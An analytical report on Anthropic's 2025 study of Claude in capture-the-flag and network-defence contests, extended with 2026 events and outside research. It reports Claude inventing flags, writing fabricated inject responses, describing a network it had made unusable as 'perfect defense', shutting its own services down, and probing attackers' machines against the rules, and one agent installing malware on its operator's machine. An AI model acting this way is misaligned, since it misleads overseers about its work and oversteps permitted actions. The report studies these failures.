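# Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude in cybersecurity competitions

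## The seven competitions and where Claude placed

Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) covers seven cybersecurity contests in which the company entered its AI model, Claude, between February and June 2025. Five were sets of security puzzles. In the other two, teams kept a company-style network running while professional hackers attacked it. Claude ranked high in three of the puzzle contests and solved no puzzles in the two hardest. In the two network defense contests, it placed 10th of 28 teams and 6th of 9.

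Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests Claude for dangerous capabilities and publishes its findings, wrote the report. Goldman (2025) wrote in *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models* that the team had about 15 researchers and was part of the company's policy division, while Anthropic's other safety teams answered to its technical leadership.

The report was published on 9 August 2025 on red.anthropic.com, the group's blog, where Anthropic lists it as "Claude Does Cyber Competitions". It is now also on the company's main website. Keane Lucas, the researcher who had entered Claude in several of the contests, presented the results the same day at DEF CON 33, the Las Vegas hacker convention, in a 45-minute talk, *Claude--Climbing a CTF Scoreboard Near You* (2025). The news site Axios had previewed the experiment on 5 August in *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against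 human hackers*.

### How the contests work

In a capture-the-flag contest, or CTF, teams solve security puzzles that each hide a secret string, called the flag. Suppose a team downloads a text file containing only `synt{ebgngr_zr_onpx}`. The curly brackets suggest a flag, but the letters are nonsense, so a player with a little practice will guess that the puzzle's author moved every letter thirteen places along the alphabet. Moving them back gives `flag{rotate_me_back}`. The team enters that on the contest website, which checks only that it matches the stored answer before awarding the points.

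Real challenges range from about this level to work that takes experts days. The flag may be inside a compiled program that the player has to take apart (reverse engineer), behind encryption with a subtle mistake in it, or in a file on a remote server that the player can read only by breaking in. Speed can also count. In the contest that Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, ran with the training company Hack The Box, teams that solved the same number of challenges were ranked by how fast they finished (Petrov and Volkov, 2025, *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*). In all five CTFs that Claude entered, the puzzles were static, meaning that no opponent reacted to what the players did.

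The Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, or CCDC, is a different sort of event. It is a US student contest that runs from qualifiers through regional rounds to a national final. Each defending team takes over a network that somebody else built. Cal Poly Pomona (2026), which hosts the Western Regional, describes the task as stepping into existing infrastructure and keeping it running. The attackers are professional penetration testers, people whose job is to break into systems with the owner's permission. (The trade calls them a red team; they have nothing to do with Anthropic's group.)

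Under NCCDC's *Rules and Requirements* (2025), the national rulebook for the 2026 season, a team earns points for keeping required services up, which a scoring program checks. It also earns points for completing injects, the business tasks that organisers hand out during play, such as writing a report or adding a service. It loses points when the attackers get in, when a service stays down too long, or when it has to ask the organisers for help with recovery. A good incident report on a break-in can reduce the penalty. Any team that attacks a system outside its own network faces immediate disqualification.

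These parts conflict. A server that nobody can reach is the safest, but it earns no uptime points and is no use to the imaginary company's customers. According to the winners, from UC Irvine (2025), the organisers of the 2025 national final made teams write risk assessments for their tools and log every change to the network, partly to discourage them from quickly switching off services to keep attackers out.

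### Why Anthropic used contests

AI companies mostly measure hacking ability with fixed benchmarks, sets of tasks that they can run in-house as often as they like. Anthropic does too. For *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025), it worked with the firm Pattern Labs on tests that ranged from single CTF challenges to simulated networks. But a benchmark score is hard to interpret without knowing how people would do on the same tasks under the same conditions. Anthropic gives five reasons for entering contests, and the first is that they provide human baselines. Claude's competitors included high-school teams, university students and professional security researchers, as well as other AI systems.

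The competitions are also long. Most last days, so Claude can fill its context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at one time, and have to keep working after that. Staff can try new prompts during a contest but don't have time to improve the model itself, so the result shows what the model can do that week. The result also tests the staff's elicitation, meaning their skill at getting the model to show its full ability through prompts and tools.

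The remaining two reasons are that CCDC attackers adapt to what a defender does, which no fixed test set can imitate, and that contest organisers write new challenges, so the answers cannot have been in Claude's training data.

These are good reasons, with two qualifications. Only two of the seven events had live opponents. Each placing also comes from a single run, which one mishap can affect, whereas a benchmark can average a hundred attempts. At Hack The Box, for example, Lucas's group started Claude 32 minutes late. Nobody can reassemble the same human competitors to test next year's model, either.

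### The placings

The figures below are Anthropic's own. The last column shows Claude's place divided by the number of competitors, so a lower percentage is better.

| Contest | Dates in 2025 | Type | Field | Challenges solved | Place | Share of field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Regional CCDC qualifier | 8 February | Network defence, 8 hours | 28 teams | Does not apply | 10th | 36% |
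| PicoCTF | 7–17 March | Puzzles, beginner to expert, for high-school students | 10,460 teams | 32 of 41 | 297th | 2.8% |
| Hack The Box AI vs Human | 14–16 March | Puzzles, open to AI and human teams | 161 teams | 19 of 20 | 30th | 19% |
| Western Regional CCDC final | Two days from 28 March | Network defence, 16 hours | 9 teams | Does not apply | 6th | 67% |
| PlaidCTF | 4 April | Puzzles, very hard | Not given | 0 | Not given | – |
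| DEF CON CTF qualifier | 12–14 April | Puzzles, very hard | Not given | 0 | Not given | – |
| Airbnb | 24–26 June | Puzzles, invited technology companies | About 180 teams | 15 of 30 | 39th | 22% |

Anthropic sums up these results by saying that Claude was "often placing in the top 25% of competitors". *Hacker, bodyguard, target* (Goldman, 2025) repeated this in *Fortune* almost unchanged. Claude placed that high in three of the seven events: PicoCTF, Hack The Box and Airbnb. In the Airbnb event, it finished six places above the cutoff, which was 45th of 180 teams. To reach the top quarter in the CCDC, it would have needed 7th place in the qualifier and 2nd in the regional. At PlaidCTF, Claude was among the roughly 70% of teams that solved nothing, so it could not have placed in the top quarter however the tie was broken. "Often" is a fair description of its results in the puzzle contests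 below expert level, but it never reached the top quarter in the network-defence events.

Even Claude's good percentile rankings depend on who was playing. PicoCTF's field of 10,460 includes 3,927 teams that never solved a challenge. Among the 6,533 that solved at least one, Claude's 297th place is in the top 4.5%, calculated from Anthropic's figures. PicoCTF's *2025 Spring Rules* (2025) describe a programme for middle-school and high-school students, and a modest score can rank well. In *picoCTF 2025*, shoutvoid (2025) reports entering a first CTF alone and coming 1,499th of 10,460, in the top 15%, with 1,835 of the 8,510 available points, about a fifth. The write-up also confirms Anthropic's figure for the size of the field. Claude's 32 solves out of 41 are more informative than its rank, and still a strong result.

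The Hack The Box placing is the easiest to check because the organisers published their own data. Petrov and Volkov report that 403 teams registered and 158 solved at least one challenge. Anthropic gives a field of 161, close to the number of active teams. That is the stricter comparison here, since 30th place among all registered teams would be in the top 7%. The organisers' ranking lists an AI entrant called FCT in 30th place, with 19 of 20 challenges solved. FCT was almost certainly Claude, since the placing matches and it is the only entrant the organisers class as a frontier lab.

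The sources still differ slightly on the number of AI teams and Claude's rank among them. Petrov and Volkov list seven AI agents, four of them with 19 solves, and place FCT third. Anthropic places Claude fourth of eight AI teams, and Axios reported that five of the eight solved 19. One more AI team with 19 solves, slightly faster than Claude, would explain all these differences.

The puzzles at Hack The Box were also fairly easy. CTFtime (2025), a site that lists such events, listed them as "Very Easy to Medium", in cryptography and reverse engineering only. DEF CON CTF is at the hard end of the scale. SRLabs' *Competing at the DEF CON CTF Finals 2025* (2025), by a member of a team that reached that year's final, calls it the contest that players widely consider the most prestigious. Claude's placings in the table closely follow the difficulty of the contests.

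The two CCDC placings need more caution. The rulebook admits only full-time students as competitors and excludes exhibition teams from the rankings. That edition dates from December 2025, after these events, but if similar rules applied earlier in the year, "10th" and "6th" are the places Claude's scores would have earned, not official results. This reading fits the belief of qweary (2026), an attacker at the March 2026 Western Regional, that the Claude team there was the first all-AI team to be scored and ranked in a live, sanctioned contest (*Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals*).

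Conditions also differed. Anthropic reports that attackers in the qualifier targeted Claude less aggressively than they targeted the student teams, and that Claude had no physical devices to defend in the regional. The regional had a stronger field, made up of teams that had qualified for it, so 6th of 9 there is not obviously worse than 10th of 28 in the qualifier.

### Which Claude?

Claude is a family of models, and Anthropic does not specify which of them played in any of the seven events. Lucas's abstract for the DEF CON talk and both of Goldman's articles about it use only the name "Claude". Petrov and Volkov describe how several of the AI entrants at Hack The Box built their agents, but FCT is not among them.

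Lucas probably used Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the March and April contests, but this is not confirmed. The best evidence is an Axios report that Lucas ran the early contests with Claude.ai, the ordinary chat website, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, when 3.7 Sonnet was the company's most advanced available model.

The CCDC qualifier took place on 8 February, before Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released. Fortune's *Anthropic’s Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the most secure model yet* (2025), from 6 March, dates the release to the week before. The group used either an older Claude or a version that was not yet public. Axios may not have been referring to the qualifier, since its newsletter, *Future of Cybersecurity* (2025), says Lucas first entered Claude in a contest "on a whim in March", at PicoCTF.

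The model used in the Airbnb contest in late June is also uncertain, because it may have been a newer one. Less than three weeks after the contest ended, Anthropic published its evaluations of two newer models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and reported marked progress for Opus. If one of them played at Airbnb, the seven results span at least two generations of Claude and perhaps three. The rise from zero solves in April to 39th place in June may therefore reflect a better model, easier puzzles, or both, and the published figures are not enough to tell which.

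## Puzzle contests: fast on easy problems, stuck on hard ones

Anthropic's staff ran Claude differently in different puzzle contests, and at PicoCTF they changed the method partway through. At first, a researcher typed the details of each challenge into the Claude.ai chat website and discussed it with Claude. Anthropic reports that Claude's score rose most slowly in this period. It rose much faster when Claude could use Kali Linux, a free operating system that human players also use and that comes with security tools.

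The comparison is rough because Claude worked on different challenges in each period, but later research suggests why using a chat window is slow. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) logged how 38 players used a chat assistant built on Claude models during a 24-hour university contest. Most players said beforehand that they preferred to understand a command before running it. In practice, they typically ran whatever the assistant suggested and sent back the output, with a median gap of 23 seconds, and they almost never rejected a command. A person working this way mostly copies text between the model and the computer, which software does faster.

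RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that people with no security expertise can solve certain CTF challenges in under an hour if they can install Claude Code. Novices previously had eight hours for the same challenges, with help from the chatbots of August 2025. The models also improved in between, so Claude Code doesn't account for all of the difference.

Hack The Box took place while PicoCTF was still running. Claude competed as an agent, running in a loop with tools so that nobody had to type each step. Staff gave it tools to read the challenge files and submit a flag when it thought it had the answer, and they ran several copies at once on different challenges. The researcher in charge, who was moving into a new apartment that day, started the script and went back to carrying boxes.

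### A quick start, then nothing

The limits of Claude's speed were clearest in the Airbnb contest in June. Claude solved 13 of the 30 challenges in the first 60 minutes and was in fourth place. Over the next two days it solved only two more and fell to 39th. The extra time helped little because Claude could not solve the remaining 15 with the tools and prompts it had.

PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifier, both in April, had no easy problems. Claude made numerous attempts at PlaidCTF but, like most teams, solved nothing. It also solved nothing at the DEF CON qualifier a week later, as Anthropic had expected.

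When Claude was stuck, it sometimes made up flags, Lucas wrote in the abstract of the DEF CON talk. Other people's agents did this too. One entrant at Hack The Box told Petrov and Volkov that much of the work on prompts went into stopping the model from guessing plausible flags. This does little harm in a contest, because the website rejects a wrong flag at once. Penetration testers have no such check, according to *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), an account by the security firm Include Security of how agents have changed these contests. Testers have to reproduce each apparent flaw and find out whether the client intended it, for example by making a page public.

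### Hack The Box as a worked example

Palisade set up the Hack The Box contest because it suspected that AI developers and researchers were underestimating their models. On InterCode-CTF, a collection of old PicoCTF problems, researchers had reported success rates of up to 40%. Palisade's team later reached 92% with the same model, after five weeks of work on the agent built around it. Petrov and Volkov wanted to know whether an open contest with a $7,500 prize pool would reveal abilities that a single team misses.

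The organisers made it easy for AI teams to enter. Players could solve all 20 challenges on their own computers, without connecting to a remote machine. The organisers aimed for a difficulty at which React&Plan, an agent Palisade had built earlier, would solve about half. React&Plan solved 14, and most of the other agents solved more.

| Agent | How its makers built it | Solved | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
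| CAI | Custom software, about 500 hours of work | 19 | 20th |
| Palisade Claude Code | Claude Code off the shelf, with a prompt for CTFs | 19 | 21st |
| FCT (probably Anthropic's) | Not described | 19 | 30th |
| Imperturbable | Claude Code and another agent, EnIGMA; 17 hours of work | 19 | 33rd |
| Cyagent | Not described | 18 | 34th |
| Project S1ngularity | Not described | 14 | 65th |
| Palisade React&Plan | Palisade's earlier agent | 14 | 66th |

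That FCT was Anthropic's entry remains an inference. Petrov and Volkov invited two frontier labs and one accepted, but they do not name it.

Five hundred hours of work, seventeen hours and a single prompt all led to the same score. The challenges were too easy to reveal differences in the agents' ability, so speed determined their ranking.

Claude kept pace with the quickest human team for about the first 17 minutes after each started. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) report in *CAI* that their agent solved one challenge four minutes before any other team. They describe it as "mostly autonomous", with some human supervision, whereas Petrov and Volkov call the agents in the contest fully autonomous. Some of the people who matched the agents' speed told Petrov and Volkov that they had years of experience and knew the standard techniques for such problems.

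No agent solved the twentieth challenge. It was also the hardest for people, with only about 14% of human teams solving it. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) suggests that players may have needed to inspect a program's memory while it ran, or that the program's code may have been scrambled too heavily for a language model to follow. The first explanation assumes that the agents could only read code, but at least two entrants used Claude Code, which can run commands, so it can't be the whole explanation.

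### Would Claude have won with an on-time start?

Claude's 32-minute delay mattered because the faster team ranked higher when scores were equal. Anthropic redrew the results as if Claude had started on time and concluded that it would have come 22nd overall and first of the eight AI teams. These placings can't both be right on the organisers' ranking, because AI agents already held 20th and 21st place, so 22nd would have made Claude the third AI agent. To overtake both, it would have had to come 20th.

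The delay can't have lowered its rank by more than ten places. According to Hack The Box, 19 human teams solved all 20 challenges, so a team that solved 19 could finish no higher than 20th.

CAI's developers, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, write that CAI found its last flag 30 minutes before the next AI team. If that team was Palisade's Claude Code, in 21st place, then Claude finished more than 30 minutes behind CAI. Finishing 32 minutes earlier would have put Claude ahead of CAI only if Claude and the eight teams ranked just above it all finished within two minutes of Palisade's agent, which is unlikely. But Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues may have left out Palisade's agents, since Palisade was one of the organisers. The next AI team in the table is then FCT, and finishing 32 minutes earlier would have put it about two minutes ahead of CAI. Claude could then plausibly have come first among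 the AI teams, though its overall place would still be 20th.

Anthropic may have arrived at 22nd place by measuring speed by something other than the time of the last flag. Two human teams with 19 solves could then have ranked between Claude and the 19 teams with perfect scores, which would make Claude 22nd overall and still first among the AI teams. The organisers' counts of AI teams also differ. Hack The Box reports 150 active human teams and eight AI teams, while Petrov and Volkov divide the same total of 158 into 152 human teams and six AI teams. The organisers probably disagreed about which teams were AI. Anthropic does not show its calculation, so "1st out of the 8 AI teams" is best treated as an estimate.

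### A broader contest a week later

From 21 to 26 March, Petrov and Volkov ran an AI track at Cyber Apocalypse, Hack The Box's large annual contest, which had 62 challenges and 8,129 registered teams. Anthropic did not take part. The best agent was again CAI, which solved 20 challenges and came 859th. Palisade's Claude Code, which had just solved 19 of 20 challenges in an earlier contest, solved five.

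Harder puzzles explain only part of the drop. About two-thirds of the challenges required players to interact with a remote machine, and Palisade's harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, was not designed for that. CAI, by contrast, fell in the rankings because its developers switched it off after three hours and other teams overtook it during the remaining days. It had solved 20 challenges and was in 22nd place when it stopped, so nobody knows where it would have got stuck.

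Petrov and Volkov used the Cyber Apocalypse results to estimate the agents' time horizon, a measure from the research group METR. It is how long a task takes humans when an AI succeeds at it half the time. They estimated about one hour for a median participant. They write in their abstract that agents can "reliably" solve such challenges, which is too strong for a 50% success rate. The estimate is probably low, though, because of the early stop and the unsuitable harness.

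### Easy and medium contests by 2026

*Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) analysed six years of PicoCTF records from Carnegie Mellon's CyLab, which runs the contest. In 2026, a year after Claude came 297th, all of the top fifty teams solved every challenge, so only their speed distinguished them. In 2025 the 50th team had finished 1,500 points behind the winner. The median time before anyone solved a given hard challenge fell to 5 minutes in 2026, after ranging from 40 to 340 minutes in the five previous years. Half of the US middle-school and high-school teams solved at least one hard challenge, up from about one in five.

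CyLab could not see what software players used at home, so Kearns and colleagues infer that AI caused the change. They consider three other explanations. Their argument against leaked flags is convincing, because leaks typically produce late bursts of solves among lower-ranked teams, whereas these solves came early and from top-ranked teams. They reject easier challenges because CyLab kept the difficulty stable, but that is the organiser's own judgement. Their argument against stronger players is weaker, because it relies on returning players having improved less than before, and they concede that the returning players may be a broader group than in earlier years.

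Some players showed direct signs of using agents. CyLab's logs contain wrong flags that arrived faster than a person could submit them. Several participants, some of them contesting a disqualification, also wrote in to explain that their agents had found fabricated flags on outside websites and submitted them unchecked.

Unlike the CyLab records, Include Security's account of BSidesSF 2026, an easy-to-medium contest in San Francisco, comes from someone who was there and used an agent. Sixteen teams solved every challenge, whereas in 2025 only the winner had come close. The top ten had automated the whole process, from spotting a new challenge to submitting its flag. The author ran Claude Opus 4.6 with little more than an instruction to solve the challenge and keep track of progress. This solved almost every challenge, but far too slowly to reach the top ten. The winners ran several models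 in parallel, with another model passing useful discoveries between them. The author, who had come fifth playing alone in 2025, guessed that the same skill without AI would now earn about 75th place.

### People against agents

Contests that separate AI teams from human ones give a better comparison. An agent had already won one by November 2025. *STRIATUM-CTF* (2026) describes an agent that ran on a general-purpose model in Claude's ordinary desktop app and won a four-hour contest against human teams at Florida State University. It solved 26 challenges, and the runner-up solved 24. The event was small, with only 22 teams solving at least one challenge.

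NeuroGrid, which Hack The Box ran the following week, was much larger. It had 36 challenges, and Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It’s 2025* compares 120 AI-agent teams with 958 human ones. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32. Three of the challenges were not solved by any AI team.

Lower down, the AI teams did far better than the human ones. Their solve rate was 3.2 times as high on average across the challenges, but many human teams that tried a challenge never solved any. Among teams with at least one solve, the AI teams' rate was 27% against 16%, or about 1.7 times as high. The ratio was about the same when Hack The Box compared only the top 5% of each group. The AI teams' advantage peaked at 3.9 times on medium challenges and fell to 3.0 times on hard ones. People who build a hacking agent for a contest probably know more about security than the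 average entrant, so some of this gap may come from their expertise.

Hack The Box describes the AI teams as working with human oversight, which could mean a lot of human involvement or very little. One of the best teams had little. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025) reports coming fifth with 38 of 45 flags without solving anything by hand. The human started the agents, noticed when they gave up and encouraged them to try another approach.

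To test how much a person can add, Tang and colleagues ran four agents, each with three Claude models, on the same 17 new challenges alongside the university contest. The best combination, a commercial agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 12 and would have come second among the human teams, for less than $100 in model fees. Both the agent and the model mattered. The weakest agent solved only three challenges with Sonnet 4.5, and the commercial agent also solved three with Claude Haiku 3.5, the oldest model.

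The developers then had their agent retry the five challenges it had failed, and gave it occasional hints. It solved two more, which would have been enough for first place, but a second try with hints is not a contest result. One of the two involved a program that opened a window, on a machine with no display. The agent had spent its whole budget trying to run the program. It solved the challenge after a person told it to read the code instead, which shows that a small correction can be enough.

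By 2026, many of the strongest teams combined people and agents. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in that year's Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, another Hack The Box contest, had registered an agent. Fifteen teams solved every challenge, up from three in 2025. The challenges and the competing teams had also changed, and Hack The Box does not claim that agents caused the rise.

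### The hardest contests

AI took longer to make progress at the events where Claude solved nothing in 2025. Include Security wrote in April 2026 that AI still could not solve most challenges on its own at DEF CON or at hxp, another expert contest. But teams had solved two challenges with major help from language models at the DEF CON final in August 2025, and by December agents could reportedly solve hxp's cryptography challenges alone. By mid-2026, Debono argued in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* that models from GPT-5.5 onwards could solve anything once considered medium-hard in a single attempt, and that only very hard challenges remained out of reach. Debono works for OtterSec, a security firm that sponsors CTFs.

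CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026) is the best account of AI at the 2026 DEF CON qualifier, where the rules allowed AI as long as people led the work. It comes from a Brazilian team of about 73 people that solved 20 challenges and placed 28th of 686, and it describes two of the challenges in detail. In one, the flag was hidden in a radio recording. An agent wrongly identified a neat pattern of 32 frequencies in the recording, and the team believed it for a while. Agents then tried many ways of decoding the result, and none worked.

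The other challenge consisted of photographs of paper strips printed with network traffic. The part containing a login cookie was missing. Team members copied out the strips by hand, and one of them realised that a checksum elsewhere in the data limited what the missing characters could be. The calculation also needed the exact second at which a server had replied. Two people got this wrong before an agent worked it out from other timestamps, and the team got the flag. Because the rules required people to lead, the team's 28th place is weak evidence of how an agent would have done alone.

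## Defending a live network: what worked and what broke

In the CCDC contests, Claude had to keep a network running for eight or sixteen hours while people tried to break it. An early mistake could make it lose points all day, whereas an agent that gets stuck on a puzzle only loses time. Anthropic entered Claude in two of these contests in 2025, both in the Western region, and in three more in 2026.

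Anthropic calls the eight-hour qualifier in February 2025 a preliminary experiment. The researchers had accidentally hindered Claude by giving it an outdated version of the tool it used to type commands into a terminal, the text-only window administrators use to control a computer.

In the 16-hour regional seven weeks later, Claude still worked only through the terminal, but a more robust tool showed it something closer to what a person would see on the screen. Anthropic says this tool helped Claude navigate a network of many machines and several operating systems. The researchers also gave Claude specialised roles, such as hardening (closing weak points before attackers use them) and incident response (working out what an intruder has done and undoing it). Anthropic reports that, with these roles, Claude kept its services running through attacks that did more damage to the students' services.

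If so, Claude's sixth place out of nine means it lost points elsewhere, presumably on injects or through penalties for break-ins. Anthropic gives no breakdown of the score.

### What the students had to defend

Anthropic admits that Claude had two advantages. It faced lighter attacks in the qualifier, and it had no physical devices to defend in the regional. The students in the regional had to protect vulnerable security cameras, for example, and Anthropic could not reproduce their exact setup.

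*WRCCDC Regionals Writeup* (moonpiedumplings, 2025), a student's account of the same regional, suggests that even a few missing cameras mattered. It describes three connected environments, two of them physical and one of those partly cut off from the internet. The organisers counted 300 physical systems and 200 virtual machines, presumably across all the teams. The student counted about 39 machines for a team that started with three usable workstations. Volunteers playing customers phoned the teams and gave 40% of their marks for answering. Organisers in costume carried off some machines, so the teams had to move services and restore backups. Printers distracted a few people on every team.

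Claude probably avoided much of this. It may also have missed out on the points for the missing equipment, but Anthropic does not explain how the organisers scored it.

The students had advantages too. Stanford Applied Cyber, which came second in both 2025 events, lists practice contests in the region from November to January on its *Cyber Defense* page. The regional teams also varied widely in strength. UC Irvine, which won the national title that spring, almost certainly competed in the region because it is in California. moonpiedumplings's team had one member who had been to a regional before, and moonpiedumplings expected to come last. Claude's sixth place falls somewhere between those two teams.

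Claude's qualifier result, tenth of 28, is harder to interpret and probably overstates how well it did relative to the student teams. Attackers create much of the difficulty in a CCDC, and Claude faced less of it than the students did, though nobody has published how much less. The pressure also varies among student teams. At the regional, according to moonpiedumplings, the attackers said they paid more attention to teams that had noticed them.

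### The aquarium

A contest of this length produces far more text than fits in Claude's context window, so the researchers had Claude write a summary of its status and progress to a file whenever it neared the limit. A fresh copy of Claude then read the summary and carried on, and the process repeated until the contest ended. Anthropic says the method worked well in general. Its weakness is that each new copy has only the information the previous one wrote down.

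One server in the regional competition exposed this weakness by showing an animated aquarium, with fish drawn in typed characters, to anyone who logged on. A language model receives every frame of such an animation as more text. A standard terminal screen holds 1,920 characters, so an animation at ten frames a second could add about 19,000 characters every second, roughly ten pages of a book.

The fish filled Claude's context window almost at once, which triggered a summary. Because nearly everything in the window was fish, the summary was about fish. The next copy of Claude started from that summary, without the instruction to log on to a server. This happened on every attempt, and Claude never got in.

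Lucas told Axios that "a human can Control+C out of that," referring to the keys that stop a running program, but that Claude "just gets amnesia". moonpiedumplings had almost the same problem at the same event, when a router began playing a very long recording at every login. The student pressed Control+C, deleted the file that seemed responsible and, when the recording still came back, switched to another terminal program that did not trigger it. This took little expertise, but it did require remembering what each failed attempt had been for.

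The harness was partly at fault. If it had cut off very long output, or copied the current task into every summary, Claude would probably have got past the fish.

### Philosophy instead of work

The other failure came in the qualifier, where Claude gradually stopped defending the network and began to write philosophy about it. Anthropic published part of the log, headed "PHILOSOPHICAL SECURITY STATUS", in which Claude goes through the machines one by one in the vocabulary of Sartre and Heidegger. The router is discarding traffic, the website is down and the sales terminal is unusable. Claude describes all of this as success, writing that "Non-access defines perfect defense". The log ends with a few lines of code that would repeat a phrase about the "love of lockdown" every second and throw the output away.

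This is a terrible contest strategy, because a CCDC scores uptime. The published weights for NECCDL, the Northeastern region's league, give half of a team's possible points for running services and half for injects, and successful attacks can take away up to 50% (the Western region's weights may differ). A team that makes every machine unreachable gives up all its uptime points to avoid a penalty that could at most equal them. It also risks further penalties for disabling services, and it can't complete any inject that needs a working server. The national rules for 2026 forbid even tools that deliberately break a team's own systems.

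Anthropic says it still does not entirely understand the behaviour. In his abstract for the DEF CON talk, Lucas describes Claude as "devolving into security philosophy when overwhelmed", but does little to explain why. Two things may have contributed, though both are guesses. According to the log, restoration must wait for "physical access", so Claude may have locked itself out along with everybody else and had little left to do except comment. The summaries could also have made the behaviour worse, since each copy of Claude would have started from the previous copy's odd report.

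Anthropic compares the episode with two others. In the Project Vend experiment, Claude ran a small shop for about a month and went through what the company calls an "identity crisis". When Anthropic left two copies of Claude to talk at length, they tended to drift into a "spiritual bliss attractor state". All three happened during long runs, and Anthropic concludes that keeping models effective, and sane, over long periods needs more research. The comparison is loose, because nobody was attacking Claude in the other two cases and neither involved declaring a broken network secure.

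### Fifth of nine in March 2026

Anthropic returned to the Western region in 2026 with two AI teams in the qualifier and one in the regional on 27 and 28 March. It does not appear to have published its own account of these entries. The fullest account is by qweary, who took part as an attacker and so was well placed to see what happened. But qweary is hardly neutral, having built an attack system out of Claude agents and asked Anthropic to pay for more of the attackers' use of Claude.

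Two Anthropic research fellows ran the regional team of 30 to 40 Claude agents. The team had the same network and injects as the students, but again lacked some of the hardware: a camera, a thermal printer and the control panel of a simulated power plant. Claude finished fifth of nine, one place higher than in 2025.

That small gain is a poor measure of how much Claude had improved. The organisers had built their largest network yet for the 2026 event, and the people Claude's agents competed against had agents too. Anthropic had given each student team $100 worth of Claude use, and the attackers also had Claude.

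According to qweary, Claude trailed most of the student teams on uptime and on points lost to attackers, the reverse of what Anthropic had reported the year before. It did better on injects, where qweary believes it sent more responses than all the other teams combined. The volunteers who graded them found more than half to be nonsensical, fabricated or incomplete. The claim about volume should be treated with some caution because all nine teams received essentially the same injects. Claude could have sent more responses than the other eight teams combined only if those teams ignored nearly all of their injects or if Claude answered many of its own more than once.

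One inject asked each team to print a message. Claude had no thermal printer, so it used an ordinary one and addressed its message to the attackers. "I do not sleep. I do not take breaks," it wrote, and listed the break-ins it had detected and the reports it had filed. The attackers and organisers loved it, although the national rules forbid competitors from starting contact with attackers during play. In the message, Claude also wrongly identified an address as the attackers' control server, and one of the backdoors it claimed to have found was a decoy.

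The attackers wrote back that Claude had the wrong address and hinted that it should look more closely at its own services and files. Soon afterwards, another attacker knocked out Claude's router. When the router recovered, Claude began to restore its services but then started shutting them down again, apparently because it now believed they were compromised. It eventually corrected this, but lost a good deal of time.

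qweary blames the message, and the timing fits. The router failure happened at almost the same moment, however, and nobody outside Anthropic has seen what the agents were reasoning. Whatever set it off, Claude had once more taken its own network offline in the name of security, an example of the operational risk that Boboila, Cadet and colleagues (2026), in *BlueSTAR*, a design for AI network defenders, attribute to unconstrained model actions.

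Claude also began scanning and probing the attackers' own machines, which should have led to disqualification under the national rules. At this event, the organisers talked to the AI team about the rules, and the team kept fifth place.

### Seventh of eleven at the national final

The national final on 24 and 25 April 2026, where Claude came seventh, is the best comparison of the five. UT San Antonio's *Students from the College of AI, Cyber and Computing identify strengths* (2026) describes the event as virtual, so physical equipment may have mattered much less than at the regionals. The ten student teams had all won their regions. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a syndicated New York Times report, says that Claude competed as an eleventh team with little help from Anthropic's staff, using up to 32 agents against the eight students on each of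 the other teams.

Dakota State University's *DSU wins National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition title* (2026) counts only the ten student teams, which suggests Claude's place was unofficial.

UT San Antonio finished one place above Claude. Its captain recalled that attackers took the team's main login systems offline, and that the students had to rebuild them from scratch while business requests kept arriving. qweary (2026) reports in *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals* that the sixth-placed student team was the first to find malware that the attackers had planted on every team's network. When the attackers activated it, only that team's services stayed up, which implies that Claude's went down.

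Claude finished ahead of four regional champions but behind the best six teams. The New York Times report's conclusion that AI systems cannot yet match the country's most promising computer science students is therefore true only of those six. Claude may have had a slightly easier time than the teams it beat, since qweary writes that organisers assigned two to four attackers to each team and Claude had two, David Cowen and Evan Anderson. Both were experienced, however, and they used Claude Code so heavily that they sometimes went out for sandwiches while it continued the attack.

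The result also applies only to models from April 2026. Kovacs reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (2026) that by December, two newer OpenAI models had beaten the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network.

The attackers who spoke to the New York Times about AI agents mostly discussed their own. Dan Borges, who was attacking a student team, valued agents for repetitive work on dozens of machines at once: "I can go fast, and I can go wide." But one agent installed malicious software on Borges's own computer to study it. "Absolutely the worst idea I have ever heard," Borges said. Cowen thought agents were only as good as the people using them. Cowen and Anderson limited theirs to narrow tasks and watched for serious mistakes.

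During a lunch run, an agent detected that a defending team had just installed new software and got in with the default password. This impressed Cowen most. The article does not name the team, but Cowen and Anderson were attacking Claude's network, so Claude had probably left the default password unchanged.

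## What Anthropic concluded about attack, and how researchers responded

Anthropic used the contest results to argue a larger point about the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more. Anthropic spreads the reasoning over several parts of its post. Put together, it runs like this:

1. AI carries out simple attacks quickly. The evidence is Claude's speed in the easier puzzle contests.
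2. Adding copies of a model is easier than finding more security experts. Anthropic suggests that a separate copy for each of Hack The Box's 20 challenges might have been faster still.
3. An attacker needs to succeed only once, while a defender has to succeed every time.
4. Defending a network is a long task, and Claude still loses its way in long tasks.
5. So defenders face a harder time than attackers in the near term, and they need AI of their own.

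Anthropic holds some of these claims more firmly than others. It bases the claim about speed on contest data, but it describes the point about copies as "arguably" true, and it calls the saying about attackers and defenders a "truism", though the post gives no evidence for it.

The conclusion covers only the near term because AI is also changing the software that people attack. There will be fewer flaws to exploit if models learn to write secure code, but if they keep making the same mistakes, those mistakes will turn up everywhere. Models could also help translate old programs from C and C++ into Rust, which rules out many common memory errors.

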